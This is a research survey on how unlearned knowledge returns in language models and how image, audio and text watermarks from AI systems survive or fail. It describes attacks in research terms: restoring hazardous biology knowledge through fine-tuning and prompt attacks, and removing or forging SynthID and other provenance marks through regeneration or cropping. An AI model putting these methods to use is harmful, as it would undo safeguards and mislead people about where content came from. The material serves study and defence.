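A model can accidentally relearn forgotten text without being trained on that text again. In one experiment, researchers made a model forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, and the model reproduced the passage. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of relearning depends more on similar sentence structure in the two texts than on their shared subject, which had been the usual explanation.

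Yoon and colleagues began with BLUR, a benchmark that had seemed to confirm the usual explanation. In BLUR, the sets of related and unrelated text differed in size, so the models trained for different numbers of steps. BLUR also scored each model only after one pass through the data, although recovery rises and falls during training. Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every set and took the best score reached during training, as an attacker would. The advantage of related text largely disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge as text about wizards.

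Their main experiment used TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors with 20 questions on each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to know all the authors, made it forget ten of them, and checked whether it could still give their full names. They then trained it on one of two harmless sets. One set asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors. They scored the similarity of two questions as

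1 − (character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one).

The questions about different authors were closer in wording to the target questions, with a similarity score of 0.45, than the questions about the same authors, which scored 0.23. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on the same authors restored no names, even though the training text contained those names. Training on the similarly worded questions restored them within a few steps. Training on similarly worded questions also restored more than training on the same authors after unlearning with NPO and with SCRUB.

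Yoon and colleagues trace this to which part of the answer the model forgot. An answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" consists of a stock phrase and a name. Unlearning made the stock phrase much less likely but had less effect on the name, so later training that restores the phrase can help the model produce the name again. The training signal from the similarly worded questions also pointed in nearly the same direction as the signal from the forgotten questions.

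If this is right, varied wording in the forget set should help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, the names did not return during later training. The model also scored higher on the authors it was meant to remember, averaging 0.31 instead of 0.16.

TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, so it matters whether the effect also appears with real knowledge. Training on similarly worded questions about other stories, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored the answers to ten trivia questions about Harry Potter. Training on a text about Harry Potter did little, even though it contained some or all of the answer to five of the ten. In a test on biology, Yoon and colleagues took sentences from a review of the enzyme ACE and replaced the important words with nonsense, so that the enzyme played a role in the "orbital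 shear cascade protocol". About 24 steps of training on this text almost completely restored the forgotten facts. This result is weaker evidence about the effect of sentence structure, because the altered text still mentioned ACE and its variants by name. Similarity measured by counting character edits also reflects both shared words and shared grammar.

The practical problem remains either way. A fine-tuning service can search customers' data for dangerous subjects, but it has no good reason to reject a set of ordinary questions because of their wording.

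### Knowledge that returns through rounding

Compression is another benign distortion. Operators often shrink a model by quantization, which rounds each parameter to one of a few values so that the model needs less memory. With N bits per parameter, the gap between neighbouring values is

Δ = (largest parameter, ignoring sign) / 2^(N−1).

If the largest parameter were 200, the gap Δ between rounding points would be 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Unlearning usually changes parameters very little, because developers use low learning rates to protect the model's other abilities. Many parameters therefore round to the same value as in the original model, and the unlearning disappears. If parameters lie evenly between the rounding points, a small change δ alters the rounded value with probability δ/Δ, which is 16 times lower at 4 bits than at 8.

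*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested variants of gradient ascent and NPO on news articles and the Harry Potter books. With methods that also protected other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of what they were supposed to forget, and 83% after 4-bit compression. Compression to 8 bits made little difference, as expected from the rounding argument.

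The original model scored 99.8 out of 100 on continuing passages from the Harry Potter books word for word. One form of gradient ascent reduced this score to 13.0, but 4-bit compression brought it back to 75.6. A model retrained without the books scored 14.3 before compression and 13.6 after it. Compression rounds the model's weights, which adds no information about the books, so the unlearned model must still have held the text.

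Compression does not restore knowledge after every kind of unlearning. In Fan and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WMDP accuracy after NPO was 28% at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits, and accuracy after RMU only moved from 27% to 26%. On the Harry Potter books, NPO's score for forgotten knowledge rose from 2.1 to 30.3 at 4 bits. RMU's score fell from 24.4 to 8.2, but its score for knowledge it should have kept also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so compression had made the model worse overall.

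Zhang and colleagues also tried making larger parameter changes in only the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. This generally reduced recovery after compression, but the method was very sensitive to its settings. In one case, a score for truthful answers fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

### Deliberate recovery

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) deliberately tried to recover hazardous knowledge. They attacked versions of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU or NPO and, for comparison, a version trained to refuse the same questions with DPO, a standard method. They had full access to each model's parameters and internal states, and to the original model or an equivalent rebuilt by fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in per cent on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4.

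| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Cancelling the internal shift that unlearning introduced | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Optimised prefix in the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing selected parameters | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
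| Reading answers from middle layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

RMU did best when the attacker tried to read answers from the middle layers and worst in every other row. RMU had been robust in earlier tests with a standard jailbreak optimiser, but Łucki and colleagues got a different result by adapting the optimiser to RMU, much as adaptive attackers did with the prompt defences. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples undid all three safeguards completely.

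RMU's developers assumed an attacker who could only send prompts, so most of these attacks fall outside their stated threat model. That assumption is reasonable for a model behind a company's interface, but not for an open-weight model, where anyone who downloads it has the access that Łucki and colleagues assumed.

RMU's collapse after fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples seems to contradict Fan and colleagues' finding that RMU withstood unrelated fine-tuning. The results may differ because the retain set for the biology questions consists of general biology, which is much closer to the forbidden material than film reviews are. Scientific papers also share a style, which might matter if Yoon and colleagues are right about structure. The models and training settings differed too, so RMU's result on school mathematics is weak evidence that it would withstand a biology company's fine-tuning.

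More recent attacks need much less access to the model. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues attacked four unlearning methods using only prompts. They used each method to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget two of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, then had another model write and revise prompts in eight styles, such as role play or claims of authority. A judge model scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, and an attack counted as successful if the score exceeded 0.2. They tested each method on 40 questions in each style, for a total of 320 replies. The success rate was 72.8% for NPO and 84.3% for RMU, with the other two methods in between, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Three of the four methods had scored above 0.9 out of 1 on the benchmark's own measure of forgetting.

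These rates probably overstate how much the models remembered. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. Some correct answers are also easy to guess. In the study's main example, a prompt gets a model to say that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which his name already suggests. A score for a model that never saw the authors would show how much guessing contributes, which the original model's 87.5% cannot show.

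Gupta and colleagues also tested ordinary variation by translating the questions into seven languages. Only 2.95% of the replies leaked the answer, but this was measured by shared words, unlike the attack rates. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks. The gap between these rates and the attack rates suggests that translation is a much weaker test, but the size of the gap is hard to judge because the measures differ.

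### Whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods mostly obscure knowledge, as refusal training does. Sree Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three depths of unlearning in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026. A model may stop expressing the knowledge, hold a weakened internal version of it, or match a model that never had it. They find that no family of methods they reviewed reaches the third depth. They also argue that the required depth depends on the threat. Stopping verbatim output may be enough for copyrighted text, but hazardous knowledge has to be removed.

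Several attacks restore accuracy without adding facts, which is strong evidence that much of the knowledge stays in the model after unlearning. Rounding the parameters or cancelling a shift in the model's internal state adds no facts, so if accuracy then returns almost to its original level, the model still had the knowledge. Fine-tuning on ten general biology examples adds very little. Fine-tuning on the forget set can teach the knowledge again as well as restore what remained, and only a comparison with a model never trained on that set can separate the two effects.

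A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. RMU looked robust until someone changed the attack. NPO may have removed some knowledge, since most of Łucki and colleagues' attacks brought it back only to about 45%, which they see as a sign of deeper unlearning. But NPO also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by six points, compared with one point for RMU, so general damage to the model may explain part of NPO's greater resistance to the attacks.

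Even the partial recovery from NPO is hard to interpret. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model that recovers to 45 or 47% may therefore have regained skill at multiple-choice tests but little knowledge of biology. This objection doesn't apply to the recoveries above 60% from RMU. Łucki and colleagues similarly caution that their prompt attack often restored the model's ability to choose the right option while its written answers stayed wrong and overconfident.

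### Making unlearning last

One response is to train a new model to imitate the unlearned one, which still contains the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), the new model starts from random parameters, so it copies the unlearned model's behaviour without inheriting the parameters that hold the old knowledge. The tests tried to remove Korean from one model and multiplication and division from another. The new models relearned these skills substantially more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated, with models retrained from scratch as the benchmark. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the attacks ran for up to 500 steps on models of up to 500 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Distillation also requires training a second model, but the developer can decide what to remove after training the first.

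A less expensive approach is to flatten the loss surface, which describes how the forget loss changes as the parameters move. Ordinary unlearning may find a point where the knowledge is suppressed but a small step in the wrong direction revives it. Sharpness-aware minimisation replaces the forget loss at θ with the worst forget loss nearby,

max of forget loss(θ + ε) over all ε no longer than ρ.

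This method shifts from an average to a maximum over the parameters, the same shift that separates accidental from adversarial failure. Fan and colleagues found that adding it to NPO improved resistance to relearning, unrelated fine-tuning and jailbreaks. However, their relearning attack was only 100 steps of four examples, and they tried values of ρ no larger than 0.1. Longer training can move the parameters outside the region the method protects.

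Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) change the internal states more directly. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, they train a model until a small classifier can't distinguish its internal states on toxic text from those on harmless text. They report that their method resists fine-tuning on 10 toxic or 1,000 harmless examples better than earlier methods do. Their largest model had 2 billion parameters, and they targeted toxic language rather than technical knowledge.

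The strongest result comes from never teaching the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the training data and then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A keyword list immediately cleared more than 90% of documents for training. The stricter version of the filter dropped every document with at least two listed terms. A looser version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones among them in the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

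These models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. That is 400 times as many training examples as Fan and colleagues used in their relearning test. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, a defence added after training. The filtered models also come close to a model that never learned the material, a baseline the unlearning studies lack. Łucki and colleagues' RMU model, by contrast, regained nearly all its accuracy from five examples. The two studies used different models and question sets, but such a large difference in resistance is hard to explain unless RMU had left most of the knowledge in place.

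The test stopped at 10,000 steps and doesn't show what longer training would do. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues ran four attacks at a single learning rate and plotted their average, so an attacker who searched for better settings might be more successful. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists or a removal request that arrives later.

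A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered biology questions well. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right papers could read them without the model. A trained biologist could, but a novice might still need the model to explain them.

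## Image and audio marks: hidden watermarks and signed metadata

A provenance mark lets people check whether a picture or recording came from an AI system, but it doesn't stop a model from producing one. By the time people check, the file has left the developer's servers, anyone with a copy can alter it, and the developer can't recall it to mark it again. An attacker may want to remove the mark so that an AI picture passes for a photograph, or forge a mark on a genuine photograph so that people dismiss it as fake.

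### How an encoder and a detector learn a watermark

SynthID, the watermark that Google DeepMind developed for Google's AI images, relies on two neural networks. The encoder f takes a finished picture x and returns a copy f(x) with a faint pattern in its pixels. The detector g gives any picture a score, and the software reports a watermark if the score passes a threshold. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how they train the two together. Training adjusts f and g to minimise

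E[ ℓ(g(t(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(t(x)), unmarked) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer, t is a simulated change to the picture, d measures how different two pictures look, and E is the average over randomly drawn pictures and changes. In each round, the encoder marks a picture, the training program crops it, compresses it or adds noise, and the detector has to distinguish the result from an unmarked picture altered the same way. If compression destroys the pattern, the penalty adjusts the encoder to produce patterns that survive compression, and the detector to recognise what is left of them.

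The limit ε keeps the mark invisible, but it rules out stronger patterns that would survive more damage. A longer hidden message also makes the mark less robust. SynthID-O, the version DeepMind offers to partner companies, hides 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

### Survival of the simulated changes

The formula doesn't reward a watermark for surviving changes that the developers left out. The networks may still handle such changes, but Gowal and colleagues write that researchers understand this kind of generalisation poorly. The team therefore compiled its own list of 30 changes that people can make on any phone or that software makes automatically, such as rotation, compression and photo filters, at strengths that leave the content intact.

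They tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs under these 30 changes, with the threshold set so that 0.1% of unmarked pictures would trigger a false alarm. It detected 99.98% of marked pictures when the strength of each change was random, and 99.72% when every change was at its most severe. The table shows the percentage of marked pictures that SynthID-O and three published watermarks detected when the strength of each change was random. Ranges come from ties between scores. All four use an encoder and a detector, and detected every unaltered marked picture.

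| Type of change | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp | InvisMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 81 | 100 | 75 |
| Noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92–93 |
| Text or logo laid over the picture | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quality (such as compression) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Spatial (such as rotation) | 100 | 84 | 25–26 | 61 |
| Several changes combined | 100 | 96 | 50 | 22–23 |

StegaStamp withstood all the noise but lost about three quarters of its marks to spatial changes. Watermarks may mainly survive the changes their developers simulated, which would explain such gaps, although the comparison doesn't test this directly. The comparison also favours SynthID-O, because its developers chose the 30 changes and had trained it to survive changes of this kind, while the other developers had worked from different lists.

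The severe setting, which Gowal and colleagues call "worst", averages over photographs and types of change, so it measures robustness to accidents. The most severe change also isn't necessarily the hardest one. They note that a small rotation can confuse a neural network more than a quarter turn does.

The limit ε also guarantees that an attack exists. The unmarked original lies within ε of the marked copy, and the detector has to report the original as unmarked, or it would flag ordinary photographs. So for nearly every marked picture, some change no larger than the watermark defeats the detector. The attacker doesn't have the original and must find such a change another way, and random noise works very poorly. If the detector were linear, the √d relation from the first section would apply, and in a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels a random push would have to be nearly 900 times as long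 as the shortest successful one. Real detectors aren't linear, so this number is only a rough guide. The next section covers a more general theorem about removal.

### SynthID against people who want it gone

Gowal and colleagues treat attackers as a separate problem. They write that security calls for a worst-case version of the training formula, and that this version "remains largely unsolved". They settle for making attacks too expensive to carry out at scale for people who can't see inside the system. Their threat models vary the attacker's access, computing power and number of queries. Attacks are much simpler when the attacker has access to pairs of the same picture with and without the mark.

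The paper gives no attack success rate for any of these threat models. Gowal and colleagues report only that they searched for attacks, added those they found to their automated tests, and made sure that SynthID withstood weak, off-the-shelf regeneration attacks. Regeneration means passing a picture through a generative model that rebuilds it, which can remove the watermark. All the published measurements are for SynthID-O, not the version Google uses on its own images.

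There may be a security reason for this silence, but under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system's security should depend only on secrets that are easy to replace. Google can update its detector at any time, but it can't change the pattern in pictures already in circulation, and it has to keep detecting that pattern. If the networks leaked, an attacker could target the watermark in every picture Google had marked with them.

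SynthID had marked more than 10 billion images and video frames by the time of the 2025 paper, and more than 180 billion images and videos by October 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). That month Google opened its detector to anyone who signs in. Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026) reports that the detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and that people make about a million checks a day across Google's products.

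A public detector helps honest users, but it also lets attackers check whether they have removed a watermark. Google limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk checking. Those limits slow down an attack that needs thousands of checks to remove the watermark from one picture, but they do little against an attack that doesn't need the detector.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MarkNull*, describe an attack of that kind. The attacker knows nothing about the watermark, can't query the detector, and has only a publicly available image generator. They tested the attack on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3, checking the results through Gemini, Google's assistant. It succeeded on all 20, and the pictures still looked good. An older regeneration attack, which used a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it), failed on all 20.

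The two results fit the way DeepMind prepared. Gowal and colleagues gave variational autoencoders as an example of an attack they had specifically tested against, and SynthID withstood one. It failed against an attack that nobody had published when they wrote. That attack succeeded 20 times out of 20, which makes a true success rate below about 86% unlikely, but the pictures came from a single generator, and Google may have improved the detector since. These caveats matter less for the attack's low computing requirements. A faster version takes half a second per picture and about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, and it also succeeded every time. If that holds for more pictures, DeepMind has not reached its goal of making such attacks too expensive at scale.

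Cao and colleagues also attacked nine other image watermarks. After the attacks, the detectors read an average of 53% of the hidden bits correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### How the ranking of watermarks depends on the attack

In 2024, *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues) introduced a common benchmark for a field in which each paper had used its own tests. Its 26 attacks fall into three classes. Twelve are distortions such as rotation, blur and compression, alone or combined. These also occur in ordinary use. Six are regenerations. Eight are adversarial attacks, which make small calculated changes to a picture so that a stand-in network misreads it, in the hope that the real detector will too.

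An, Ding and colleagues tested StegaStamp and two watermarks built into the image generator. Stable Signature alters the generator's last stage so that every picture it produces is marked. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise the generator starts from, and its detector works backwards from the picture to recover that noise.

Regeneration destroyed Stable Signature and seriously damaged Tree-Ring, which earlier research had found robust to it, but only mildly affected StegaStamp. Adversarial attacks on the image's internal representation worked well against Tree-Ring but not against Stable Signature. Tree-Ring's detection rate fell almost to zero when the attacker had the same publicly available encoder that the generator used. The better choice between these two watermarks therefore depended on which attack a developer expected.

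StegaStamp did well against both, but spatial changes removed three quarters of its marks in DeepMind's test. It also left more visible traces than any other watermark in that test, which probably explains part of its robustness.

Attackers no longer need specialised tools to remove watermarks. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose image editors with a short text request and no knowledge of the watermark. They tested PRC, a newer watermark that, like Tree-Ring, starts from the generator's noise. Blurring the pictures left PRC's detection rate at 100%, but an open model called FLUX reduced it to 26%. Also using OpenAI's GPT-4o on the pictures that FLUX had failed to clean reduced it to 6%.

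Another target, VINE, was designed to survive AI editing and did far better at first. Generative models tend to redraw fine detail, so VINE puts its mark in the broad, gradual variations across a picture. Five kinds of regeneration left its detection rate between 88% and nearly 100%.

Pleimling and colleagues then noticed faint marks along the edges of pictures watermarked with VINE. When they cropped 0.7% from the pictures and enlarged what remained to the original size, the detection rate dropped from 100% to 6.6%. In a picture 512 pixels wide, this crop removes less than two pixels from each side. Earlier studies of cropping had typically removed 10%.

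They chose this crop after studying VINE, and they acknowledge that this makes it an adaptive attack. But someone trimming a picture to fit a web page would cut off the same edge without knowing about watermarks. VINE had withstood AI editing, a more sophisticated threat, but failed under an ordinary crop. Attackers can crop too, so VINE's failure rate against adversaries was already high, and its good scores against AI editing covered only part of what an attacker could do.

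### Audio marks under ordinary and deliberate change

Audio watermarks hide a pattern in a recording's waveform or frequencies. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, rebuilt nine of them from public code and tested them on speech and music. They applied 22 types of change, in 109 configurations, to more than 200,000 marked recordings in all. None of the nine watermarks survived every configuration.

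Wen and colleagues call all of these changes removal attacks, but many of them happen without an attacker. The first group consists of noise, compression and changes of file format, which may occur whenever somebody edits or shares a recording. The second imitates playing a recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again, which also happens when someone films a room with the radio on. The third uses AI to convert or imitate a voice, and Wen and colleagues trained 35 models to do this. These changes are much more likely to be deliberate attacks, though people also convert voices for fun.

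The headline result can't separate these cases because it counts a watermark as failing if anything on the list removes it. A watermark that fails only under voice conversion is counted the same as one that fails under everyday compression. The developers' own claims are more informative about accidents. They had mostly claimed robustness to noise, compression and similar processing, but had not claimed that any of the nine watermarks would survive re-recording. Re-recording is one of the most ordinary things that happen to sound, and nobody had shown that these watermarks would survive it.

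The study tests deliberate removal by a weak attacker, who knows nothing about the watermark and can't query its detector. Failure against such an attacker is strong evidence that a watermark is weak. Voice imitation is a different case, because a model that has learned a voice from marked recordings produces a new recording that never had a mark. This is a failure for a singer who wanted the mark to follow her voice, but the mark in the original file is still there. All nine watermarks tested have public code. The study did not include SynthID's audio version, so its robustness remains an open question.

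### False alarms and forgery

A detector can also report a mark where it should not. To control how often this happens by accident, Gowal and colleagues compare a picture's score with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked. They compute

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1),

and report a watermark only if p is below a chosen limit. If the limit is 0.1%, at most 0.1% of unmarked pictures will trigger a false alarm. The guarantee holds only if new pictures resemble the n comparison pictures, so an unusual kind of photograph can cause more errors.

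If all of the million daily checks were on unmarked files, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. Google says that false detections are very rare, but according to Rijo it gives no rate for the public detector. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that the detector labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google then updated the detector. The denials alone don't show that the labels were wrong, because the label also covers real photographs edited with AI, but the update suggests that at least some of them were.

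The formula doesn't protect against forgers, because a forger doesn't pick pictures at random. Researchers at the University of Maryland showed this with earlier watermarks. They removed marks from AI images and also added marks to images made by people, which set off false alarms, according to Kate Knibbs's WIRED article *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* (2023).

A forger might copy the pattern from an AI picture onto a photograph. SynthID's developers tried to prevent this by making the pattern depend on the picture, with a training penalty for patterns that still work after being transferred. They publish no figures on how well this works. Someone who wants to discredit a photograph may not need to forge the pattern, since a trivial edit with an AI tool that adds SynthID would give the photograph a genuine mark.

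An attacker can also remove and forge watermarks in a single step. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that adding a second watermark to a picture can erase the first, because embedding a watermark and removing one are nearly the same optimisation problem. The attacker needs only a working encoder, and can then plausibly claim to have made the picture.

### Signed metadata

Cryptography defends much better against forgery. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes an open standard for signed metadata. Software that follows it attaches a note to a file, stating for instance which company's model produced the picture and who later edited it. The software computes a short digest of the content and signs the digest and the note with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a forger alters the picture or moves the note to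 another one, the digest no longer matches, and the forger can't sign a new one without the secret key.

The signature is similar in this respect to the keyed code that would have protected the Wi-Fi packets in the first section. But a Wi-Fi receiver can discard any packet that lacks a valid code. Most pictures online have no signed metadata, so people can't treat its absence as a sign of tampering. An attacker can therefore delete the metadata to hide a picture's origin without raising suspicion.

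Signed metadata can also be lost by accident. OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to its images since 2024. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company writes that uploads and downloads can remove it, and that resizing, changing the file format or taking a screenshot can break it. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so the new file doesn't include the metadata. Signed metadata is very hard to forge but may not survive even ordinary handling, which is nearly the opposite of how a watermark behaves.

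### Two layers together

OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July, alongside the signed metadata. The section on the European code covers the legal duty to use two layers. The technical case for doing so rests on accidents. If the two marks fail independently, then

chance of losing both = chance of losing the metadata × chance of losing the watermark.

Suppose that sharing independently strips the metadata from 90% of files and the watermark from 0.3%. Only 0.27% of files would then lose both. Metadata adds little for shared files in this example, because 99.7% of them keep the watermark, but it has other advantages. It can hold far more detail than a watermark, and it can cover images in which a watermark is hard to hide, such as nearly uniform ones, which Gowal and colleagues say a company may choose to leave without a watermark.

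The multiplication doesn't apply to an attacker, who can remove the marks one after the other. Regenerating the picture to remove the watermark may also remove the signature, because regeneration produces a new file. Against deliberate removal, the pair is only about as strong as the watermark alone, which Cao and colleagues' attack removed from all 20 of their pictures. OpenAI's public checking tool accounts for this by giving no verdict on whether a picture came from OpenAI when it finds neither mark.

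How much using both marks helps against forgery depends on how the checker combines them. If either mark is enough to label a picture as AI-made, a forger can ignore the signature and fake only the watermark. If the checker requires both, the forger has to defeat the signature as well, but the checker will treat every picture that lost its metadata in an upload as unmarked.

Gowal and colleagues explored a way around this choice. The company stores a compact description of each picture it generates, and accepts a watermark only if the picture also matches a stored description. A watermark forged on a genuine photograph would then fail the check, and the loss of metadata would not matter. However, false matches become more common as the store grows, so the company would have to delete older descriptions, and the check would stop working for those pictures.

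## Text watermarks: the mark in Claude's writing

Text has less room for a hidden mark than a picture. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has more than 65,000 places where software can make an invisible change. A page of writing has a few hundred words, and readers notice a wrong one. Developers of text watermarks therefore often hide the signal in choices between words that would work equally well.

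In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models would mark their text in this way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the reason is the European Union's AI Act (see the next section). After the words "The weather today was cold and", a model might continue with "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally determines which. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Both words still appear, but anyone with the key can check whether a passage matches the choices the key would have produced. The method adds no hidden characters or information about the user, and it doesn't push Claude towards words it would not otherwise have considered.

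The signal is weak when Claude has few free choices. For example, only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Short passages, factual writing and computer code therefore carry less of the mark, though code comments can carry some. If Claude only corrects the grammar in a person's text, there may be too few corrections for the mark to be detected. Anthropic expects some of the mark to survive light editing, but expects a rewrite that replaces every word to remove it. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. A positive result therefore means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not necessarily that it wrote the text.

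In August, Anthropic promised a detector soon. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* shows that by December 2026 it was still in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Most people can't test for the mark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Neither of Anthropic's pages gives a rate of false alarms or misses. Anthropic does describe one way developers can lose the mark by accident. If they change settings such as temperature for unrelated reasons, text from six older models may not carry it reliably.

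Outsiders can still test SynthID-Text, the published method behind Claude's mark. It is the text counterpart of Google's image watermark, and Google has used it on text from Gemini since 2024. Anthropic uses its own version and has not published the exact settings, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), so results for SynthID-Text are only a guide to how Claude's mark would perform.

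### How SynthID-Text picks a word

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a knockout tournament between possible next tokens. A version with three rounds works as follows:

1. The software combines the secret key with the last four tokens to compute a number called the seed.
2. From the seed, three scoring functions each give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
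3. The software draws eight candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first score goes through, and a coin toss breaks ties.
5. The four winners meet in two matches on the second score, and the last two meet on the third. The final winner becomes the next token.

A detector with the key can recompute the scores for each token in a text and average them without using the model. Ordinary text averages about 0.5 because the scores didn't influence its writer, while marked text averages higher.

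How much more depends on how free the choice was. If two different tokens meet in the first round, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, so its average is 3/4. If a token meets a copy of itself, the average stays at 1/2. Two draws produce the same token with probability c = p₁² + p₂² + …, where the p's are the model's probabilities for each token, so the winner's average first score is

1/2 + (1 − c)/4.

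For an even choice between "overcast" and "grey", this comes to 0.625. If the model is 99% sure of one word, the figure is only about 0.505. Each round reduces the variety among the candidates, so later rounds add less.

Averaged over all possible seeds, both sides of a match are equally likely to win, so the tournament leaves each word's overall probability unchanged. When DeepMind compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses, users' approval rates differed by 0.01%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

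### The effect of editing on the score

The arithmetic of detection is easier to follow in an older scheme, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. At each step, the key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the model leans towards green words. The detector counts the green words G in a text of T words. An unmarked text should have about T/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √(T/4), so the detector computes

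z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

If 130 of a text's 200 words are green, z is 30/7.07, or 4.24. With a threshold of 4, about one unmarked text in 30,000 triggers a false alarm.

Editing breaks the link between some words and the key, and those words are then green only half the time. If a share b of the links breaks, z falls on average to (1 − b) times its old value. Light editing that breaks 5% of the links lowers z to about 4.03 on average, just above the threshold. The result varies by about 0.3 either way, so the lightly edited passage has only about an even chance of still triggering the detector. Rewriting that breaks 60% of the links lowers z to about 1.70 on average, which is too low for detection.

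A longer text can lose a larger share of its links and still reach a z of 4, because z grows with the square root of the length. With the same share of green words, a text of about 1,100 words would still reach 4 after losing 60% of its links.

Changing a word can break more than one link. In the published SynthID-Text settings, the seed depends on the last four tokens, so a new token affects its own score and the next four seeds. If an editor changes a random share p of the tokens, about (1 − p)⁵ of the links stay intact. Changing 1% of the tokens breaks about 5% of the links, and changing 17% breaks about 60%. Scattered corrections like a proofreader's therefore do more damage per word than rewriting one paragraph.

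### Measured detection after edits and rewriting

DeepMind acknowledged in its 2024 paper that edits and paraphrasing weaken the mark. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) reports that DeepMind's paraphrase test gave an AUC of 0.7 for texts of 1,000 tokens. AUC is the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

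*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader early comparison. The table shows the percentage of marked texts that detectors still caught, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms. Unigram is a green-list scheme that uses the same list throughout, so changing a word affects only that word's contribution to the mark.

| Change to the text | SynthID-Text | Unigram |
|---|---|---|
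| None | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Synonyms | 91.9 | 97.6 |
| Misspellings | 92.8 | 73.8 |
| Typing errors | 32.1 | 93.0 |
| Swapped words | 41.5 | 92.9 |
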